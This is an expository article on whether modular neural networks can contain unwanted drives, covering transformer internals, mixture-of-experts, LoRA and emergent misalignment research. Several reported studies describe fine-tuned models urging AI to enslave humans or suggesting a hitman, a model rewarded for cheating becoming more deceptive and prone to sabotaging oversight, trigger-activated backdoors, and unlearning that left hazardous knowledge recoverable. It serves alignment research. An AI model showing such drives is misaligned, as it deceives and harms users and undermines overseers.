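# Does Modularity Contain an Unwanted Drive in a Neural Network, or Does the Drive Spread?

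## What are a module and a drive, and what would containment mean?

A large language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Developers first train it on a large body of text, then fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples) to shape its behaviour. Fine-tuning can also produce unintended tendencies. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model misbehaves broadly after being fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow domain.

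Modularity is the division of a network into parts that developers can train, switch off or replace separately. Engineers mostly adopt it to save computation and memory, but it might also make a network safer. If an unwanted tendency sat in one part, a developer could monitor or delete that part. Whether this works depends on how the parts communicate. In the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, all the parts communicate through one shared channel.

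### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer first replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open models in which this vector holds 2,880 numbers.

Each layer then does two things. Its attention heads move information between positions: a head at one position assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, forms a weighted mix of what it reads there, and adds the result to its own position's stream. After that an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on one position at a time, reads the stream and adds its own output. Leaving aside a rescaling step called normalisation, the layer computes

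u = h + Attention(h)

h′ = u + MLP(u)

where h is the stream entering the layer and h′ the stream leaving it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token.

The plus signs matter for containment because each stage adds to the stream without replacing anything. The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and everything earlier stages wrote. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer writes there persists until a later layer cancels it, and any later layer can read it.

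This does not rule out isolation. A single attention head works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues pointed out that two heads can easily write to separate subspaces and never interact. Trained models do contain something like private channels. The NeurIPS paper *Talking Heads* traces cases in which early layers write a feature into a low-rank subspace and later layers read it out. But the residual stream has limited room for separate subspaces. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the preceding layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

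A feature is a direction in activation space that represents a concept or tendency. (Activations are the numbers a network computes as it runs, whereas its weights are set during training.) *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats components such as heads and neurons as places in the architecture, and features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses. Many components may contribute to one feature, and one component may contribute to many features.

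In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this deliberately by training a tiny network to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored extra ones at overlapping angles. The overlap causes interference, which means that one active feature looks like several others being slightly active to whatever reads the stream. The team thought it very unclear how far results from such small networks extend to real ones.

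Standard interventions on a network include ablation and steering. Ablation switches off a component, usually by setting its output to zero. Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. To find candidate directions, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites activations as a sparse sum of features, many of which people can interpret.

### Experts, adapters and circuits

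In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, many sub-networks called experts take the place of a layer's single MLP. A router, a small learned function, decides which few of them process each token. The layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts,

where x is the stream vector at that position, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is the weight that the router gives it. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, introduced the sparse form of this layer, in which most of the weights gᵢ are zero and the corresponding experts need not run at all. The gpt-oss routers compute one score per expert from the stream vector, keep the top four, and convert those four scores into weights that sum to one. The larger model chooses from 128 experts in each layer and the smaller from 32.

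The layer then adds its output y to the residual stream, as an ordinary MLP would. All tokens still share the attention heads, the embedding and unembedding matrices, the normalisation weights and the routers. Some designs also share part of the expert layer. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) set aside certain experts to process every token regardless of the router, so that common knowledge would collect there and the routed experts could specialise. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a more recent open model, has two shared experts and 128 routed ones, six of which run for each token.

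The relative size of the common part depends on whether one counts all the weights or only those that act on a given token. Calculated from OpenAI's published parameter table, attention and unembedding make up a little over 1% of all the weights in the larger gpt-oss model, but about 30% of the weights that act on any given token. In the smaller model, the share of weights acting on a token is about 34%. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) uses the same accounting for MoE models in general. Sparsity reduces only the number of feedforward weights used per token, because every token passes through the attention and unembedding weights. When fine-tuning updates the whole model, the model can therefore store a good deal of what it learns in weights outside the experts.

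An adapter is a small set of new weights trained on a frozen model. The commonest kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, designed to make fine-tuning cheap. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA leaves W untouched and uses

W + BA

in its place, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. For a square matrix of width 12,288, the size found in GPT-3, a rank-one adapter trains 24,576 numbers where full fine-tuning would train about 151 million. Unlike an expert, an ordinary adapter has no router. W and BA multiply the same input and their outputs add, so the adapter acts on every token. LoRA limits the size and shape of the change to the network and places no limit on the topics that the change affects.

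A circuit is a set of components, such as attention heads and neurons, that together produce a behaviour. Researchers look for circuits in existing models instead of designing them in advance. To test a circuit, they ablate all its components and check whether the behaviour fails. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used a typical method. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they ranked components by estimated influence on the answer and, in their main analysis, kept the top 10%. The task's circuit was the set of components kept in at least half the examples. As a control, they ablated random components matched in number and type, because removing any tenth of a network does some damage.

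### Facts, skills and drives

A drive is a disposition to act in a certain way across many situations. An example is a tendency to recommend the dangerous option to anyone who asks for help, whether about cleaning products, savings or a quarrel with a sister. A drive differs from knowledge, such as the fact that bleach and ammonia together give off toxic gas, and from skill, such as the ability to draw up a workable cleaning schedule for a hospital ward. Two models could have the same knowledge and skill but completely different drives.

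People who evaluate AI systems usually call such dispositions propensities, and they have begun to measure them separately from capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) tested four, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism (the habit of giving opinions outside one's competence). Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in task performance. A capability test compares an ability with a task's difficulty, and extra ability does no harm. Each item in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) instead has a lower and an upper bound, which makes sense because too much or too little of a trait like risk aversion can spoil a task.

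The same battery uses system prompts, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, to shift a model along a scale from −3 to +3. Because a prompt changes no weights, a model that acts cautiously under one prompt and recklessly under another must already contain what it needs for both behaviors. Fine-tuning may only have to change which behavior is the default.

Much of the strongest evidence about modules concerns knowledge rather than drives. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with a removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They used gradient routing, in which the type of each training example determines which parameters it may update. They defined a capability informally as the ability to perform a particular type of task, and measured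 it by how well a model predicted text from each subject.

Several features of that setting may not carry over to drives. A subject has its own vocabulary, and when Roland and colleagues switched off a module, the extra prediction error fell mainly on a sparse set of subject-specific tokens. A tendency to mislead, which has no vocabulary of its own, affects which of two ordinary sentences the model produces. Sorting training text by topic will therefore not isolate it, and average prediction error may barely reflect it.

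Withholding data also works differently for a drive than for knowledge. A model that has never trained on virology cannot infer much of it from its other training text, which is why filtering the data is such a strong standard for removal. But ordinary text is full of liars, cheats and bad advisers. A model that has never seen a harmful fine-tuning example has still learned to represent such characters, and a little harmful fine-tuning may be enough to make it act like one. Developers also shape much of a model's behavior after pretraining, through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether those stages would reinforce or erode the separation they achieved.

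None of this proves that drives are harder to contain than knowledge, and they could be easier. If a single direction in the residual stream carries a drive, there is only one thing to find, whereas virology consists of thousands of separate facts. Gradient descent also writes facts and drives into the same kinds of weights. A method that has contained knowledge is therefore worth trying on a drive, but we won't know whether it works there until someone tests it.

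### Three senses of containment

A drive is confined in behaviour if it shows only in the domain where it was trained. It is localised if a small, identifiable set of parameters or activations carries it. It is removable if deleting part of the network ends the drive, leaves other abilities intact, and a little further training does not bring the drive back. Evidence for one of these properties is easy to mistake for evidence of another, so it helps to look at cases where a drive has one but not another.

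Suppose a developer fine-tunes every weight of a model on bad investment advice mixed with good advice on everything else. The model may well give bad advice only about investments. But the change could be spread across all the layers, so that no small set of weights is responsible and the developer could not delete it without also damaging the model's ability to answer money questions. The drive would then be confined in behaviour, but neither localised nor removable.

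Suppose instead that a few dozen heads and MLPs produce harmful advice on every topic, and that the model also depends on those components for ordinary work. A researcher could locate the drive but couldn't remove it without damaging that work. Skills often appear to share components in a similar way. Li and Subramani studied six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models. With one method of finding circuits, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits shared most of their components, chiefly MLP blocks.

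Tracing circuits down to individual neurons made them much more specific to their tasks, but typically only about 4% of the neurons in one example's circuit belonged to the common circuit for the task. The word "identifiable" in the definition also needs some care, because the circuit found for a task depends on the method used. On a scale where 1 means identical, the two methods' component-level circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, less than the 0.56 overlap between the first method's circuits for two different tasks.

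With LoRA, a drive can be removable without being contained in any other sense. Suppose a developer trains a high-rank adapter on every weight matrix to give harmful advice on all subjects. The drive then appears on every subject, and it need not sit in a small set of weights, because a full-rank adapter can change the network roughly as freely as ordinary fine-tuning. Subtracting BA still fully restores each original matrix W, because training never changed the base weights. Hu and colleagues proposed this subtraction as a quick way to switch a model between tasks. It also discards anything useful that the adapter learned, and the developer must have kept the adapter and know which one to subtract.

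The last clause of the removability definition requires a relearning test, which involves fine-tuning the model after removal and measuring how fast the drive returns. The result should be compared with that of a model that never had the drive, because enough harmful examples can teach the drive to a clean model too. In their main experiments, Roland and colleagues used 512 text sequences per subject for their version of the test. They expected more data to produce partial recovery even in models that had never seen the subject.

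Without a test of this kind, a model that has stopped showing a behaviour can be mistaken for one that has lost it. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or behaviour. In *GRIP*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that standard unlearning methods often altered an MoE model's router and left the knowledge in place. The router sent tokens to other experts, and the experts that held the hazardous material went unused. An attacker with access to the weights could force tokens back through those experts and recover 11% of the knowledge, compared with 3% once the team had constrained the router.

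### A worked example

A small calculation shows how a module's parameters can be isolated while its effect is not. Suppose the residual stream has four numbers at each position. The first marks code, the second marks prose, the third is a "harm" feature and the fourth is a "care" feature. The text is a code token followed by a prose token.

The first layer has two experts, and its router sends the code token to one and the prose token to the other, each with weight 1. The prose expert writes (0, 0, 0, 1). The code expert originally wrote nothing. Fine-tuning on harmful code changed only that expert's weights, and it now writes (0, 0, 2, 0).

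The second layer is a shared attention head. For each token, it takes a weighted average of the third number at the positions the token attends to and adds that average to the token's own third number. The code token comes first, so it attends only to itself. The prose token attends equally to both positions, so it receives 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.

| Stage | Code token | Prose token |
|---|---|---|
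| Embedding | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| After the expert layer | (1, 0, 2, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| After the shared attention head | (1, 0, 4, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 1) |

Finally, a shared output layer scores a harmful reply at three times the third number and a helpful reply at twice the fourth. At the prose token, the harmful reply scores 3 and the helpful one 2. The softmax, which converts scores to probabilities, gives the harmful reply a 73% chance. Before fine-tuning, the scores were 0 and 2, and the chance was 12%. The code expert never processed the prose token, but its output reached that token through a head that fine-tuning did not change.

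Ablating the code expert brings the figure back to 12%, so the drive is localised in this network and can be deleted. The drive is not confined to code, but its spread depends on code appearing earlier in the text, since a prompt with only the prose token stays at 12%.

Superposition opens another path. Suppose the model has a fifth feature, bluntness. Four dimensions cannot hold five directions all at right angles, so let bluntness lie along (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8). A later component measures bluntness by multiplying the stream by that direction, entry by entry, and adding the results. From the code expert's vector alone it gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, even though nothing in the network wrote any bluntness.

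If fine-tuning can also update the shared weights, the harmful reply may no longer depend on code in the prompt. Fine-tuning raises the harmful reply's score at code tokens, and gradient descent can do this either by changing the code expert or by adding a constant 3 to that score in the shared output layer. In the second case, a prompt with no code also gives scores of 3 and 2, the same 73%, and ablating the code expert changes nothing. Freezing the shared weights during fine-tuning would prevent this, but the drive could still spread through attention and superposition.

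## Why does harm trained in one domain appear in others?

A toy network can spread harm from code to prose because someone chose weights that make it do so. Researchers found by accident that real language models do something similar. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first posted the finding as a preprint in February 2025, then published it in *Nature* in 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

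### The insecure-code experiments

The team fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The requests did not mention security, and the answers came with no comment or warning. The model had rarely written insecure code before this training, but afterwards it did so for more than 80% of new requests.

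The team then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. Some answers asserted that AI should enslave humans. Another suggested that a user who was tired of their husband hire a hitman. GPT-4o itself scored each answer from 0 to 100 for both coherence and alignment with human values. According to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the team discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment.

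Control experiments narrowed down the cause. Models trained in much the same way on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code is not enough by itself. The team also trained models to comply with harmful requests (jailbreak fine-tuning), and these did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models, by contrast, typically still refused explicit harmful requests but gave harmful answers to users who had not asked for them. The effect also disappeared when the training answers contained the same insecure code but the users had requested it, for example for teaching.

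That last control shows that the skill of writing insecure code is not what spreads, since both sets of models learned it. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent made the difference, because slipping a flaw into a trusting user's code is malicious and supplying one on request is not. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* released with the article, a referee proposed instead that the educational framing may be a strong benign cue that overrides the generalisation, with no inference about intent. The results fit both explanations, and under either one, whether the same code teaches a drive depends on how it relates to the request.

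A second dataset had no obvious harm in it. The team told GPT-4o to be evil and misaligned, had it continue 14,927 number sequences, and then deleted the instruction from the data. The sequences contained many numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Models trained on them also gave misaligned answers, but mainly when the test question used the format of the training data, with a list of numbers in front and a request for a short comma-separated reply. Models trained on numbers that GPT-4o had produced without the evil instruction showed almost no misalignment in any format.

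Format also affected the code models. When the team required answers in a Python template, misalignment rose in every insecure-code model, including some that had shown none on the plain questions. A test in ordinary English can therefore miss the drive. The group also trained models that misbehaved across topics, but only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word.

### How large is the effect?

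The 20% figure comes from one model and one dataset, and later work varied both. In *Thought Crime*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2025) released datasets of subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four smaller open models on the same datasets. The table combines their rates of misaligned answers with those for insecure code. The studies used different judges and training settings, so small differences between rows mean little. A dash marks a combination with no comparable figure.

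| Model | Insecure code | Medical advice | Legal advice | Security advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 48% | 40% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4–6% | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-32B | – | 18% | 5% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | – | 35% | 25% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | – | 28% | 17% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 23% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | 21% | 21% | 27% |

When Vetter and colleagues trained the same four models on good advice from the same domains, the rate never exceeded 0.42%.

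Sceptics have focused on the third row. The cleanest replications on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, give rates of only about 4 to 6%. The eight test questions also came from the team that reported the effect. On 48 further questions that the team had fixed in advance, GPT-4o's rate fell to 5.7%, barely above the 5.2% of a jailbreak-tuned model. The *Nature* referee noted that every other model then tested scored around 3% or less on those questions. The high rates in later work mostly come from training on bad advice written in plain English. Many of the test questions also ask for advice in plain English, so a model that goes from bad medical advice to bad marital advice has not generalised very far.

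GPT-4.1 is the best evidence against the complaint about size. Its insecure-code training data looked no more like the test questions than GPT-4o's did, yet its rate was 48%. The *Peer Review File* adds that GPT-4.1 also scored much higher than GPT-4o on the questions fixed in advance. With the same data, GPT-4o-mini showed almost no effect and GPT-3.5 very little. The low rates on open models therefore seem to be due at least as much to those models being weaker as to the effect being fragile.

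The objection that the training data resembles the test is stronger. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested it by changing the format of datasets while keeping the content. For instance, they turned bad advice about blood donation into a function that returned the same advice. Switching from advice to code cut the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average. So roughly half of the measured effect depends on the training data having the same format as the test, and the rest remains when the format changes.

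Similarity of form also cannot explain how far harmful content spreads beyond the training subject. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including car maintenance and mathematics. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice proposed robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Even with a stricter grader than the original one, the team found broad misalignment from every set of wrong advice. Subtle errors produced slightly more misalignment than exaggerated ones.

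The same study found the effect with reinforcement learning. The team had the reasoning model o3-mini write its own answers and rewarded the inaccurate ones. A reward is one number per answer, which carries far less information than 6,000 written examples, but misalignment spread beyond the training domain in many cases. Rewarding cheating on real coding problems had a narrower effect. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment questions but became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

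Two results count against another explanation, that the training merely removes a model's safety training. The explanation is reasonable, because jailbreak fine-tuning does something similar and the GPT-4o figures of 5.7% and 5.2% are consistent with it. But Wang and colleagues got similar results from a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and Betley and colleagues saw the effect in a base model, which has had only pretraining. The base model result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model answered everything in code. The team had to embed the questions in a web application, which made them similar to the training data.

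There is no longer serious doubt that harm trained in one domain can spread to others. How broadly it spreads depends on the model and on how closely the test resembles the training data, and any explanation has to account for this variation as well as the spread.

### The geometric account

In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) attribute the spread to superposition. If features overlap, training that strengthens one also strengthens its neighbours in proportion to their similarity, which can be shown with a single weight matrix.

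Let a layer turn an input vector x into an output h = Wx, which it adds to the residual stream. Give each feature i a direction dᵢ of length one, and measure the feature's strength as sᵢ = dᵢ · h. Suppose that the training loss L falls as one target feature t gets stronger, at a rate g:

∂L/∂sₜ = −g

Because sₜ = dₜ · Wx, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the weights:

∂L/∂W = −g dₜ xᵀ

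Gradient descent moves against the gradient with a step size η, so the weights change by

ΔW = ηg dₜ xᵀ

Now give the layer some other input x′. Its output changes by

Δh = ΔW x′ = ηg (x · x′) dₜ

and the strength of any other feature j changes by

Δsⱼ = dⱼ · Δh = ηg (x · x′)(dⱼ · dₜ)

Both directions have length one, so dⱼ · dₜ is the cosine of the angle between them. If they are perpendicular, the cosine is zero and feature j does not change. Superposition makes perpendicular pairs rare, so many features change slightly.

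Suppose that fine-tuning on insecure code raises the target feature by 2 on a training prompt, and that a "malice" feature has a cosine of 0.3 with the target. Malice then rises by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 on that prompt, although no training example rewarded it. Suppose also that a harmful reply starts 4 points behind a helpful one, which gives it a probability of 1.8%. If each unit of malice adds 3 points to the harmful reply's score, the 0.6 increase shrinks the gap to 2.2 points and raises the probability to 10%.

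The other factor in the formula, x · x′, measures how much the new input resembles the training input. For a question where this product is half as large, malice rises by only 0.3, so the gap is 3.1 points and the harmful reply has a probability of about 4%. The same weights therefore have a larger effect on prompts that more closely resemble the training data, as the experiments found.

Real training changes many layers at once, usually with a more elaborate optimiser than plain gradient descent, and the loss depends on more than one feature. If malice made the training answers less likely, later steps would reduce it. But a dataset of coding requests contains no questions about husbands or world government, so training on it doesn't penalise malice in answers to such questions.

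Minegishi and colleagues found that fine-tuning data is more likely to cause emergent misalignment when its sparse autoencoder features lie close to toxic features, according to a summary by Vetter and colleagues. Minegishi's group also used this closeness to filter training data.

More tests have examined whether harm spreads to inputs that resemble the training prompts. Li and colleagues took 822 prompts from real chatbot users, all of which a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activations on each prompt lay from its average activations on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, they scored the answers for evilness. Nearer prompts tended to get worse answers in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. The correlation was −0.07 before fine-tuning, so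 the model was not already giving much worse answers to the nearer prompts.

The figure of −0.73 somewhat overstates how well distance predicts misalignment. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes noise, and reported the layer with the best result, although many other layers showed the same trend. In the three advice datasets, nearer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. The insecure code dataset did not have this confound. Distance also failed to predict how misalignment changed when the team paraphrased a prompt or added random tokens to it.

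Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues got a more modest result with a different method in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They used a prompt's activations before fine-tuning to predict 22% to 52% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. They also found that the more the training and test prompts overlapped in activation space, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted the activations on both. We would expect this from the derivation, because ΔW moves the output along dₜ for every input and only the amount varies.

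The evidence for the specific claim about superposition, that harmful features are neighbours of the trained one, is the closeness of the SAE features. These input-side results do not show this, because any training method that changes a network more for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones would produce the same results.

### The persona account

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for an explanation in the model's internal changes. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle of GPT-4o. They then compared each feature's average strength before and after harmful fine-tuning, on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, and kept the 1,000 features that had risen most. Finally, they steered GPT-4o with each of these features to find the ones that made it misbehave without making more than 10% of its answers incoherent.

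Ten features stood out. The most powerful, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text and to jailbreak prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character without rules. Several others respond to sarcasm, including long satirical passages of bad advice.

When the team added the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers like those of a comic-book villain. Subtracting the direction from the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. The rise in this one feature also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one among the team's fine-tuned models.

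Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to characters, such as liars and bad advisers, that a model learns to represent during pretraining. Such a character is more likely than a good one to give bad car advice, so strengthening it lowers the loss on a dataset of that advice. The stronger character also affects the model's answers on other subjects. This explanation has some support from the reasoning models, which sometimes named an alternative persona, such as a "bad boy", in their written reasoning after being rewarded for wrong answers.

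In these data, the drive is less unified than the word "persona" suggests. Steering with the toxic persona feature led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did cause errors. Different training sets strengthened different mixtures of the ten features. Insecure code had the most distinctive mixture, and models trained on it were more likely to mention a desire for control and less likely to give wrong answers. A developer who monitored for only one persona would miss some of these behaviors.

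Monitoring the features may still reveal a drive earlier than monitoring behaviour. The team mixed good examples in with the bad ones and found that mild misalignment appeared once bad answers made up 25% of the data for health advice and 75% for code. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero.

Vetter and colleagues repeated the analysis on the four open models in the lower half of the table. They picked about 30 candidate features per model by reading descriptions of what each feature responds to, and about a fifth of the candidates induced misalignment when steered. Steering one feature in Gemma 3 27B, which also responds to requests for an evil or uncensored assistant, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning the same model. In three of the models, they also steered random features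 from the same pool of strongly shifted features. The random features produced misaligned answers 0.2% of the time or less on average, compared with 2 to 5% for the candidates. This suggests the effect is specific to the candidates, although most of them had little effect and a few had a large one.

However, the same study found that the features fine-tuning had shifted most were not the ones with the strongest steering effects. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the feature that best induced misalignment in an aligned model did not reliably realign a misaligned one, although subtracting a different Gemma 2 feature reduced the rate of misalignment to about 1%. Adding a feature can show that it causes the behaviour, but only subtracting it shows that a particular misaligned model depends on it. A model seems to have more ways of producing bad behaviour than any one fine-tuned version uses.

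The team also searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features. They found stories of villains and domination, as the persona account would suggest. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did. One plausible reason is that villainous replies to users train a model to act as a villain, while stories train it only to write about villains. Nearly all the evidence on emergent misalignment comes from machine-written training data like these pairs.

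### Where the accounts agree and what would separate them

On both accounts, fine-tuning strengthens something already in the model, and the change spreads because the model represents every topic in the same activation space. The two accounts may describe the same features. Wang and colleagues found that the directions of their ten features were significantly more similar to one another than the directions of random features were, so the personas are also close together in that space.

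The persona and geometric accounts disagree about why training strengthens the harmful feature. In the persona account, the feature is strengthened because a malicious character makes the bad training answers more likely. In the geometric account, training can strengthen the feature even if it has no effect on those answers, because it lies near another feature that does make them more likely.

The persona account more easily explains the control in which users asked for insecure code. An honest teacher would also supply the flawed code when asked, so training on it does not push the model toward malice. If the strengthened feature were "insecure code", the geometric account would wrongly predict the same spread in the control as in the original experiment. Its defenders can answer that the feature is something like "harming a trusting user", which the control data lack. They may well be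 right, but the geometry does not show which feature training will strengthen, and the account cannot predict anything without that information.

Li and colleagues gave models an evil persona through a prompt and found that distance from the fine-tuning data no longer mattered. They think their results refute the persona account, but the results rule out only the idea that fine-tuning switches a model to an evil character on all subjects equally. Fine-tuning could still act through persona features. A prompt precedes every question, whereas fine-tuned weights respond more strongly to some inputs than to others, so they could activate a persona feature strongly near the training data and weakly far from it.

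Their other objection is harder to answer. If one persona lay behind every case, models trained on different harmful data should change in the same direction. In the model Olmo, Li and colleagues found a cosine of 0.77 between the changes produced by bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those produced by medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made its misalignment worse. By contrast, *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour*, a NeurIPS paper, reports fairly high cosines between the weight updates from different narrow tasks. The results may conflict partly because of the method. Li and colleagues took a difference of average activations, which mixes the drive with everything else that training changed, including the habit of writing code. An SAE can pick out one shared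 feature from such a mixture. Until someone runs both methods on the same fine-tuned models, whether one persona lies behind every case remains an open question outside GPT-4o.

A more direct test would compare harmful features with harmless ones. If the geometric account is right, how much a feature strengthens depends only on its cosine with the trained feature, so a harmless feature should strengthen as much as a harmful one with the same cosine. Vetter and colleagues looked at the 200 features that strengthened most in each model and found that the majority had no visible connection to alignment, even after subtracting the effect of training on good advice from the same domain. This gives some support to the geometric account, but they did not check whether features with a higher cosine strengthened more.

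Another test would prevent fine-tuning from changing the model along the harmful direction and measure how fast it learns the narrow task. If the target and harmful directions have a cosine of 0.3, removing the harmful part of each update leaves the target feature rising 1 − 0.3² = 91% as fast, so the geometric account implies a slowdown of about 9%. The slowdown should be clearly larger if the persona accounts for much of the drop in loss. Researchers have already reduced misalignment by suppressing such directions during training, but that result is expected under both accounts, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

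## Why does training settle on the general drive instead of the narrow habit?

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on bad medical advice. Because the training questions are all medical, the model can fit the data by learning to give bad advice only on medical questions or by learning to give bad advice on everything. Personas and overlapping features explain how a model could learn the general rule, but not why training so often produces it when the narrow rule would also fit the data.

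Researchers describe such cases as circuit competition. Several circuits can give the right output on the training data, and training strengthens some at the expense of others. The outcome depends on how quickly training can build each circuit, how low a loss the circuit reaches, and how large its weights have to be.

### Grokking as a competition between circuits

The best-studied case is grokking. A small network first memorises its training examples, answering them perfectly while failing on new ones. Its training loss then barely changes, but after much more training it begins to answer new examples correctly.

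Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute this to a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit that both answer the training examples correctly. The circuits differ in efficiency, meaning how high a score a circuit gives the right answer for a given weight norm (the overall size of its weights). Efficiency matters because developers usually add a penalty on large weights, called weight decay, to the training loss:

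L = cross-entropy + (α/2)‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. Cross-entropy falls as the right answer's score rises, which pushes the weights up, while the penalty pushes them down. Once both circuits exist, training can reduce the total loss by shifting weight from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one, even if the network's answers on the training data stay the same.

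As an invented example, suppose the right answer needs a score of 10, and each point of score from the generalising circuit adds 4 to the squared norm. The memorising circuit has to store every example, so suppose each of its points adds 1 for every 100 training examples. With 900 examples, getting the full score by memorising adds 90 to the squared norm, while generalising adds 40, so each point that moves to the generalising circuit lowers the squared norm by 5. With 200 examples, memorising adds only 20, so the score shifts to the memorising circuit instead. The two circuits add the same amount at 400 examples.

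Treating a circuit's norm as proportional to its output is a simplification. In the team's toy model, training either drops the less efficient circuit or keeps a weaker version of it, depending on how the norm grows with the output. Grokking in the toy model also requires the generalising circuit to be learned more slowly than the other circuit. When both were learned at the same speed, the network generalised from the start.

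The team tested the theory on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113. As the dataset grew, networks that could only memorise needed a larger norm to produce the same score, while networks that generalised did not. The theory also predicted that a network that had already generalised would go back to memorising if it was trained further on a small enough subset of the same data. Nobody had reported this effect before, and the team observed it. Test accuracy collapsed when the subset fell below a certain size, which did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

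The role of weight norm is in dispute. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking without weight decay while the norm kept rising, and *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) lists similar counterexamples from other groups. By contrast, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of the same width all grokked at nearly the same norm. Varma and colleagues knew that grokking can occur without weight decay and suggested that gradient descent itself has a similar bias to weight decay. These results don't refute the idea of competing circuits, but norm is probably only one of the factors that determine which circuit prevails.

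The analogy with unwanted drives is also loose. A narrow habit would work on medical questions the model has never seen, so unlike a memorising circuit, it need not become less efficient as the number of examples grows. In grokking, the efficient circuit arrives late, whereas emergent misalignment can appear within one pass through 6,000 examples. If the general drive displaces the narrow habit in a similar way, it must be quick to learn as well as efficient.

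### The losing circuit can survive

Circuits also compete after training, each time a model answers a prompt. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gave the small language model GPT-2 false statements, such as "The iPhone was developed by Google," each followed by the same sentence with the last word missing. One mechanism recalls the fact (Apple), and another copies the word from the prompt (Google). Copying won on 96% of 10,000 prompts.

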